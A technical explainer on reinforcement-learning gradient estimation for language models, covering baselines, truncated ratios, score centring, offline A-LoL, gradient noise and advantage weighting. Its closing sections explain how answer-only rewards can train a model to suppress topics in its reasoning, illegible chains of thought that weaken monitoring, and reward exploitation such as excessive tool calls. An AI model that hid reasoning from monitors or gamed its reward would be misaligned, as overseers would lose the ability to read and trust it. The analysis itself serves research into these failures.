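When responses are sampled from the current policy, a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Weighting by the exact importance ratio preserves this property when the responses come from another policy, but truncating the ratio breaks it, so the baseline can then introduce bias.

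Suppose a response is a single binary token. The sampler chose 1 with probability 0.5, the current model does so with probability 0.6, and training caps ratios at 1.1. The ratio for 1 is 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1.1, and the ratio for 0 is 0.8. The average weighted gradient is

$$0.5\times1.1\times0.4-0.5\times0.8\times0.6=-0.02$$

If every response earns a reward of 1, the rewards give the model nothing to learn, but training without a baseline still pushes its probability of a response from 0.6 down towards the sampler's 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward prevents this change.

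Let $\tilde s$ be the log-probability gradient multiplied by the truncated or clipped ratio. Then, for a fixed baseline,

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R-b)\,\tilde s\big]=\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(R,\tilde s)+\big(\mathbb E_\mu[R]-b\big)\,\mathbb E_\mu[\tilde s]$$

The covariance measures how the reward and the weighted gradient vary together, and it doesn't depend on the baseline. Han and Hu aim to estimate this covariance. With exact ratios, $\mathbb E_\mu[\tilde s]$ is zero, so the covariance is the usual policy gradient. When the ratios are truncated, the last term remains unless the baseline equals the sampler's expected reward.

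If only token 1 earns the reward, the true gradient in this example is 0.24. The average update is 0.22 without a baseline and 0.23 with a baseline of 0.5. The right baseline removes part of the error, and truncation causes the rest.

#### Why sequence ratios and token ratios differ

With one truncated ratio per response, subtracting the group mean from the rewards solves the baseline problem. The differences sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every response's weighted gradient doesn't change the total. The unwanted average $\mathbb E_\mu[\tilde s]$ therefore cancels, because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Han and Hu prove that in this case RLOO gives an unbiased estimate of the covariance, and that Dr. GRPO does too, apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$.

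With token ratios, the unwanted average depends on the text so far:

$$\bar s_t=\sum_v\mu(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,f(\rho_v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\rho_v$ is the ratio for vocabulary token $v$, and $f$ is the truncation, mask or clipping rule. Different responses pass through different prefixes, so their sums of $\bar s_t$ differ and the group mean can't cancel them. Han and Hu show that the average update then contains an extra term:

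$$\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar s_t\Big)$$

Truncation can change a token's probability even when the token has no effect on the reward. After a correct beginning, the expected advantage is positive and truncation pulls the token's probability towards the sampler's, whereas after a mistake the expected advantage is negative and truncation pushes it away. These effects cancel only if they are equal and opposite in parameter space. If correct responses are shorter than wrong ones, they also contribute fewer of these updates.

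Han and Hu's analysis covers rules that depend only on the ratio. PPO's rule also depends on the sign of the advantage, so the choice of baseline can change which tokens drop out of the update.

### Centring the log-probability gradient

The remedy for token ratios is to subtract the unwanted average from each token's weighted gradient:

$$f(\rho_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\bar s_t$$

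Marek and Ryabinin introduced this as score centering ("score" is the statistical term for the log-probability gradient). It makes the average zero after every prefix, so a constant reward produces no average update, and any baseline independent of the response again leaves the average update unchanged. In the one-token example, the average update becomes 0.23 for every baseline, rather than 0.24, because the ratios are still truncated. The prefixes also still come from the sampler.

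The sum over the vocabulary is exact in principle, but storing all the sampler's probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store the probabilities of only the 128 most likely tokens at each position. They fill in the rest from the training model's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. In their tests, this worked as well as the full sum and changed the training time by less than 1%.

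They argue that this unwanted average, which they call drift, is the main cause of collapse under mismatch. Without ratios, drift trains the model to imitate the sampler wherever the expected advantage is positive. The sampler is a distorted copy of the current model and receives that model's new parameters after each update, so the errors build up, whereas imitating a fixed model would be harmless.

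Their largest test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with increasingly coarse quantization in the sampler. With 8-bit floating point, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also reduced the KV cache to 4 bits, the uncorrected method collapsed within 200 steps, while centring reached 52% and TIS 51%. With 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, centring reached 30%, TIS 12%, and every other method under 5%.

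Centring clearly helps when mismatch is severe but makes no visible difference when it is mild. Marek and Ryabinin used severe settings and short responses as a stand-in for long training runs with milder errors, which they did not test. When they updated the sampler only every 64 steps, centring alone did worse than centring combined with TIS or masking. An old sampler gives tokens different probabilities, so the ratios are still needed to correct for the difference.

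### Training entirely on old data

At the extreme, the dataset is fixed and the sampler never changes. Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), which Baheti, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Leftover Lunch* (2023), treats each complete response in such a dataset as a single action. It first fine-tunes a reference model on the data and trains a small network on top of it to predict the expected reward for a prompt, $V_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The advantage of a response is its reward minus this value. A-LoL discards every response whose advantage isn't positive and trains on the rest with the gradient

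$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\big(R(x,y)-V_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

PPO-style clipping limits the ratio. One variant replaces it with 1, which gives supervised fine-tuning weighted by advantage, and another uses token ratios.

Discarding negative advantages avoids a problem specific to offline training. When training uses fresh samples, a bad response soon becomes too rare to be sampled again. A fixed dataset still contains it, so without a ratio each pass lowers its log-probability further, without limit. Marek and Ryabinin saw this contrast when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic puzzle. Offline training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0, whereas online training under mismatch was least stable with those rewards and most stable with group-centred ones.

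Baheti and colleagues compared A-LoL with PPO and several offline methods, including Direct Preference Optimization. On a dataset of helpful and harmless assistant replies, models trained with A-LoL wrote the most diverse responses, and human judges rated them safer and more helpful than the alternatives. On three other generation tasks, A-LoL improved several rewards even when the data were noisy. These tests measure style, safety and relevance, so they provide little evidence about how A-LoL performs on long chains of reasoning.

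Keeping only positive advantages also changes the objective when rewards are graded rather than binary. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are cautious and always score 0.6, while the other half are risky and score 1 or 0 with equal chance. The expected reward is 0.55. With negative advantages set to zero, the average advantage is 0.05 for cautious responses and 0.225 for risky ones, so training favours the risky style even though its average score is only 0.5. With negative advantages included, training would favour the cautious style.

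Lambert describes Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which keeps the negative examples but limits their effect. It uses no ratio for positive rewards and a sequence ratio capped at 1 for negative ones. As a bad response becomes less likely, its ratio approaches zero and training pushes its probability down less.

Another weakness of A-LoL is that its ratio compares the current model with the reference model, even though people or other models may have written the data. The ratio is an exact correction only if the reference model matches the dataset's distribution. And because A-LoL never samples from the policy during training, it can't find a better response than those in the data or penalize a mistake that only the policy would make.

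## How much do noise and coarse credit matter in practice?

Noise and coarse credit do little harm when a model learns to write short chat replies, and probably more when it learns from long chains of reasoning, though few experiments separate their effects from those of other problems. Some of the failures blamed on them come from the reward itself, and a less noisy gradient would make those failures appear sooner rather than prevent them.

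### The case that noise is harmless

*Back to Basics* makes the best-known argument that gradient noise matters little in practice. It fine-tuned two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, with a learned reward model. It argues that a pretrained policy's gradients are already stable because the policy puts most of its probability on a few of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In the Llama model, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 had more than 90%. If the gradients are already stable, reducing their variance further would not justify the added bias.

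PPO's $\lambda$ controls that trade-off. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0 reduced the training reward each time. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing both the clipping and the importance ratio did no harm. The table shows the percentage of each model's replies that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
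| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Critic as baseline only ($\lambda=1$) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The argument from concentrated probabilities is weaker than it looks. As shown earlier, the average squared logit gradient of a token is $1-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)^2$, which is at least one minus the probability of the most likely token. If that top probability averages 60%, the squared gradient averages at least 0.4 per token, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin flip and nearly 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens.

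The short length of the replies better explains the mild noise. The Llama model's replies averaged about 60 tokens with RLOO, so their squared token gradients add up to at least about 24. For a 10,000-token response, the total would still be about 400 even if its tokens were only a tenth as uncertain.

The $\lambda$ experiment changes bias and variance together, because a lower $\lambda$ relies more on the critic. This critic's errors hurt more than its reduction in variance helped. The win rates of RLOO and REINFORCE separate the two effects better, since both methods are unbiased. RLOO with four responses has a better baseline and averages over more samples, and its win rate was 6 to 9 points higher. So even on short replies, reducing noise without adding bias seems to have helped.

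PPO's poor results are also weak evidence against critics. On Llama dialogue, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, and GPT-4 judged which reply was more helpful. In the VAPO experiments, shrinking responses were a sign of a badly trained critic. *Back to Basics* also tried only two learning rates for PPO, against three for RLOO. The 32-point gap on Llama therefore probably reflects a PPO run that went wrong.

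The result on clipping applies to nearly fresh samples, because every method took only two gradient steps per batch.

### Evidence from longer responses

On longer tasks, VinePPO, which assigns credit more finely, outperformed both PPO and RLOO, and in tests of the Optimal Token Baseline, every other method collapsed. However, the methods in both comparisons differed in more than the amount of noise.

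Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many advantage formulas on the same task. They trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with up to 8,192 tokens per response, and a 32-billion-parameter model with up to 32,768. All runs of a given model started from the same checkpoint. When comparing how quickly the policies lost randomness, they adjusted the learning rate so that differences in advantage size did not decide the result.

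On LiveCodeBench, a test of 454 programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% in one attempt before reinforcement learning. REINFORCE without a baseline raised this to 29.4%, and GRPO raised it to 37.4%. When responses are sampled from the current model, subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of a prompt's average gradient. This suggests that most of the 8-point difference comes from noise, from responses sampled by older versions of the model, or from effective step size.

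Noise is a plausible cause, because the model solved most prompts either nearly always or almost never. If it solves a prompt every time and rewards are 1 and 0, REINFORCE reinforces every response at full strength, while GRPO leaves them all alone. (The formulas in the paper fit rewards of +1 and −1 better. REINFORCE would then also push at full strength against every response to a hopeless prompt.)

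### Does variance cause collapse?

Standard optimisation theory predicts that noise slows training but doesn't ruin it if the steps are small. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the usual bound. An update with step size $\eta$ changes the expected reward, on average, by at least

$$\Big(\eta-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)$$

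where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The noise term shrinks with $\eta^2$, so a small enough step always leaves a gain. If $n$ is the ratio of variance to squared gradient, the best step size is $1/(L(1+n))$, and the guaranteed gain is $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2/(2L(1+n))$. When $n$ is large, doubling the noise halves the progress per step.

The bound is negative when $\eta>2/(L(1+n))$, so a learning rate that was safe at the start can become too high later, once the gradient has shrunk but the noise has not.

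The most direct test is to add noise to the reward. *Back to Basics* added random errors with standard deviations of up to 5. The reward itself had a variance of about 3 in the paper's Llama runs. If the variance was similar in the noise experiments, the highest noise level multiplied the mean squared advantage by about nine. RLOO reached a lower reward with noise but was relatively robust. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the top-ranked response, lost much more.

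Wang's household-task experiment supports the same conclusion for longer tasks. A random bonus did real damage, but training collapsed completely only when the model could exploit the bonus. Marek and Ryabinin likewise prevented collapse by removing a systematic drift in the average update. The main evidence against this conclusion is the stability of training with the Optimal Token Baseline, but that paper did not measure the true variance. A better test would take a run that reliably collapses and change only the number of responses per step.

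"Collapse" also refers to several different failures. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about his own small-scale runs, treats loss of randomness, faulty routing in mixture-of-experts models and exploited rewards as separate problems. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The ranking in one of his evaluations changed when he increased it from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 with 500, so some reported differences between methods may be noise in the test.

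### Equal variance, different learning

Changing the baseline can affect learning even when the gradient's mean and variance stay the same. In the earlier example of one token with two options, the policy chooses the rewarded option with probability 1/4. Variance is quadratic in the baseline, with its minimum at 0.75, so baselines of −0.25 and 1.75 give the same variance. The table shows the updates each produces to the rewarded option's logit.

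| Baseline | After the rewarded option | After the other option | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.25 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1.75 | −0.56 | +0.44 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With the low baseline, the policy reinforces whichever option it samples, and three times out of four that is the wrong one. A run of wrong samples makes the right option rarer and another such run more likely. With the high baseline, the policy lowers the probability of whichever option it samples, so it keeps trying both. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour committal and the second non-committal.

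Chung and colleagues tested this with three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, which the policy initially chose with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Some of the fifteen runs settled on the option that paid 0.7 when the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance one. Every run found the best option when the baseline was 0.5 above it, although both baselines make the gradient estimate equally noisy at any given policy. They also prove that in one such problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong option, while a noisier baseline finds the right one with certainty.

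This gives a reason unrelated to variance for using the expected reward as the baseline. As training proceeds, high-reward options usually have smaller gradients, so the expected reward is higher than the minimum-variance baseline, which makes it the safer choice.

These results use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update. For a single choice, it divides the sampled option's weight by its probability, so sampling a rare option causes a huge step. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this method's variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. With the expected reward as the baseline, the method still converges to the best policy because its updates are less aggressive.

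Suppose, for example, that a policy has two options and chooses the rewarded one with probability $p$. If the baseline is also $p$, the natural-gradient update is $(1-p)/p$ after the policy samples the rewarded option and $p/(1-p)$ after it samples the other. An option that the policy samples nearly every time therefore produces a very small update, whether or not it is the rewarded one.

Language models normally train with the ordinary gradient, which does not divide by probability. Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with it in small problems. But the effect needs updates large enough to change what the policy samples next. If the steps in the table above were tiny, many of them would average out before the policy changed, and the two baselines would produce almost the same learning curve.

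### Balancing successes and failures

Decugis and colleagues apply a related idea to language models. For a prompt with success rate $p$, they write the update as

$$m_S\,\bar S_+-m_F\,\bar S_-$$

where $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are again the mean log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses, and $m_S$ and $m_F$ are the total weights on each. Subtracting the group mean makes both weights $p(1-p)$. They then divide the weight on failures by a factor $\delta$, so $\delta=0.5$ doubles it.

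They treat this balance as independent of how much weight hard and easy prompts get. On average it isn't. With fresh samples, $\bar S_+$ averages $\nabla_\theta p/p$ and $\bar S_-$ averages $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, so the average update is

$$\Big(\frac{m_S}{p}+\frac{m_F}{1-p}\Big)\nabla_\theta\,p$$

Changing the balance changes only the size of a prompt's average update, not its direction. For $\delta=0.5$ the multiplier is $1+p$, so a prompt with 95% success gets nearly twice the weight of one with 5%. Any other effect of the balance must come from noise, large steps, clipping or old samples.

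Decugis and colleagues instead derive an average effect on entropy, the randomness of the policy. Their formula for the change in entropy $H$ after one step is

$$\Delta H\approx\eta\big[(m_S-m_F)H-\operatorname{Cov}(A,\log\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The first term can't be right for fresh samples. If every response had the same advantage $c$, the average update would be zero and the entropy would stay the same, but the formula gives a change of $\eta cH$. The term also has the wrong sign for their explanation that extra weight on successes makes entropy fall faster.

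In their experiments, entropy did follow the balance closely. Old samples could explain this, because their system samples and trains at the same time, and the previous section showed that extra positive weight on old samples trains the model to imitate the sampler. Entropy did not predict learning speed or the share of problems solved within 100 attempts, so a fall in entropy does not necessarily mean worse performance.

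Their own method, FADE, changes the weights during training. It multiplies each advantage by $(1-\bar R)^{\alpha-1}$, which favours hard prompts when $\alpha$ is above 1, and divides the advantages of failures by $\delta$. $\alpha$ is 3 when the average success rate is 30%, 1.5 at 50% and 1 at 60%. FADE keeps $\delta$ at 1 until entropy drops below a target, then lowers it to no less than 0.3, which puts more weight on failures.

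The table gives percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Method | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 100 attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Double weight on failures | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Fixed preference for hard prompts ($\alpha=2$) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
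| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

On the smaller model, a fixed preference for hard prompts achieves most of FADE's gain over GRPO. On the larger model, FADE leads GRPO by 1.1 points in one attempt, which is smaller than the reported standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6. Those deviations come from evaluating a trained model repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs.

Score differences between weighting schemes may be large. On AIME 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 46.1% with GRPO, 27.4% with the fixed preference for hard prompts, and 58.7% with a version whose average update favours very hard and very easy prompts equally. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of these differences comes from the weights.

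Decugis and colleagues also warn that weighting failures too heavily concentrates the change in the model's output layer along one direction and blocks further learning. Their results are mixed. With a high entropy target, 91% of that layer's change (measured by its squared size) lay along one direction, compared with 54% with a low target. But the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the high target had the higher one-attempt score on AIME 2025, 31.3% against 27.8%.

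### Tokens that move against their advantage

Uniform credit assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, but an update doesn't move all their probabilities in the same direction. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured every token's log-probability before and after single GRPO updates. For nearly half the tokens, it moved against the sign of the response's advantage. The proportions of tokens whose log-probabilities rose and fell were about the same in correct and wrong responses.

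The reason is that tokens share parameters. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_k\,(s_j\cdot s_k)$$

so it depends on every other token's advantage as well as its own. Cheng and colleagues found that the products $s_j\cdot s_k$ are large mainly when both positions contain the same token and the model was unsure of it both times. When they left such tokens out of an update, the token under study ended up with a lower log-probability than after the full update in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% for random tokens.

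The updates to a word that appears in both correct and wrong responses therefore largely cancel, as they did for "It's" in the toy example. Consistent with this, training on correct responses alone mostly boosted formatting and template words, while GRPO put more of its update on words used in reasoning. The model also succeeded more often when it continued from boosted tokens than from suppressed ones, even when those tokens came from wrong responses.

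Cheng and colleagues call this hidden credit assignment. An unbiased gradient should do this with enough samples, and their measurements suggest that some of it happens within a single update. The reversals alone are weaker evidence, because pure noise would also move about half the tokens in the wrong direction. Success after a token also depends on the prompt and the earlier text, so the change in success rate would measure credit better.

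They also argue that cancellation reduces variance because the gradients of two responses to the same prompt usually overlap. For fresh, independent samples, this overlap averages zero because each response's log-probability gradient averages zero. The overlap can still be positive in a particular batch.

The idea leads to two simple changes: keeping all the responses to a prompt in the same optimiser step, and balancing positive and negative responses within each step. Cheng and colleagues report better mathematics results at several model sizes. There is also another reason to make the first change. Group-mean advantages sum to zero only over the complete group, so splitting the group across steps can leave one step with mostly positive weights and the next with mostly negative ones.

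### What developers use

In much recent work, researchers keep credit uniform and try to make training more stable. Decugis and colleagues list 28 advantage formulas, including four of their own, all of which give every token in a response the same weight. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat success, failure and difficulty.

Some developers of large models also control the size of updates. MiniMax-M2 caps importance weights, as described earlier. According to Decugis and colleagues, Microsoft AI's 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes adjusting PPO's upper clipping limit to hold the policy's entropy at a target. These choices show what developers find practical at scale, but not that uniform credit beats finer credit for the same amount of computation.

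### Is the credit at fault, or the reward?

Noise can reinforce unwanted behaviour by chance, in which case more samples would help. But if the behaviour actually increases the expected reward, even exact token credit would reinforce it.

Flawed reasoning that reaches correct answers can belong to the second kind. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a sound method that is right 60% of the time and an unsound shortcut that is right 70% of the time. The expected reward before the choice is 0.65, so choosing the shortcut has an exact advantage of +0.05. A flawed step that never affects the answer has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage it on average. The remedy in both cases is a reward that checks the reasoning.

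The same applies to agents. Verma reports that a small search agent made excessive tool calls when no part of the reward scored its behaviour. If another search raises the chance of success from 60% to 61% and the reward doesn't penalise it, searching again increases the expected reward.

A reward that scores only the final answer can change the reasoning before it. Suppose a scorer gives 0 to answers that mention a certain topic and 1 to all others. Suppose also that the answer mentions the topic 50% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The expected reward is then 0.5 when the reasoning mentions the topic and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training suppresses the topic in the reasoning even though the scorer never reads the reasoning. Finer credit assignment would suppress it more efficiently.

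This matters for people who read a model's reasoning to monitor the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning and then gave a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The comparison covers 14 models that differ in many ways, so it can't identify the cause.

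Noise could contribute to odd wording, because wording that doesn't affect the reward can drift at random. The effect is small in the coin-flip example. Over 100 steps of 100 responses each, with a baseline and updates of constant size, the decisive logit would move by $25\eta$ and a typical idle one by $0.25\eta$, because the idle logit's random moves partly cancel. Shared parameters could make the drift larger in a real model. Odd wording might also help the model reach correct answers, or training might not reward readability. Repeated training runs could help separate these explanations, because random drift should differ between runs and shrink with larger batches, while useful wording should recur.

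Random rewards are another way to separate credit from side effects of the algorithm. If the reward is independent of the response, an unbiased gradient averages zero, but PPO's clipping biases the gradient. For example, suppose the sampler chose option 1 of a binary token with probability 0.5, the current model chooses it with probability 0.6, and the clipping limits on the probability ratio are 0.9 and 1.1. The advantage is +1 or −1 at random.

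| Advantage | Contribution when the token is 1 | Contribution when the token is 0 | Average update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0 (clipped) | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| −1 | −0.24 | 0 (clipped) | −0.24 |

With clipping, the average update moves the model back towards the sampler, whichever advantage the response gets. Without clipping, the average update would be zero in either case. A systematic effect of clipping could therefore explain a rise in accuracy under random rewards, and repeating the run with fresh samples and no clipping would test this.
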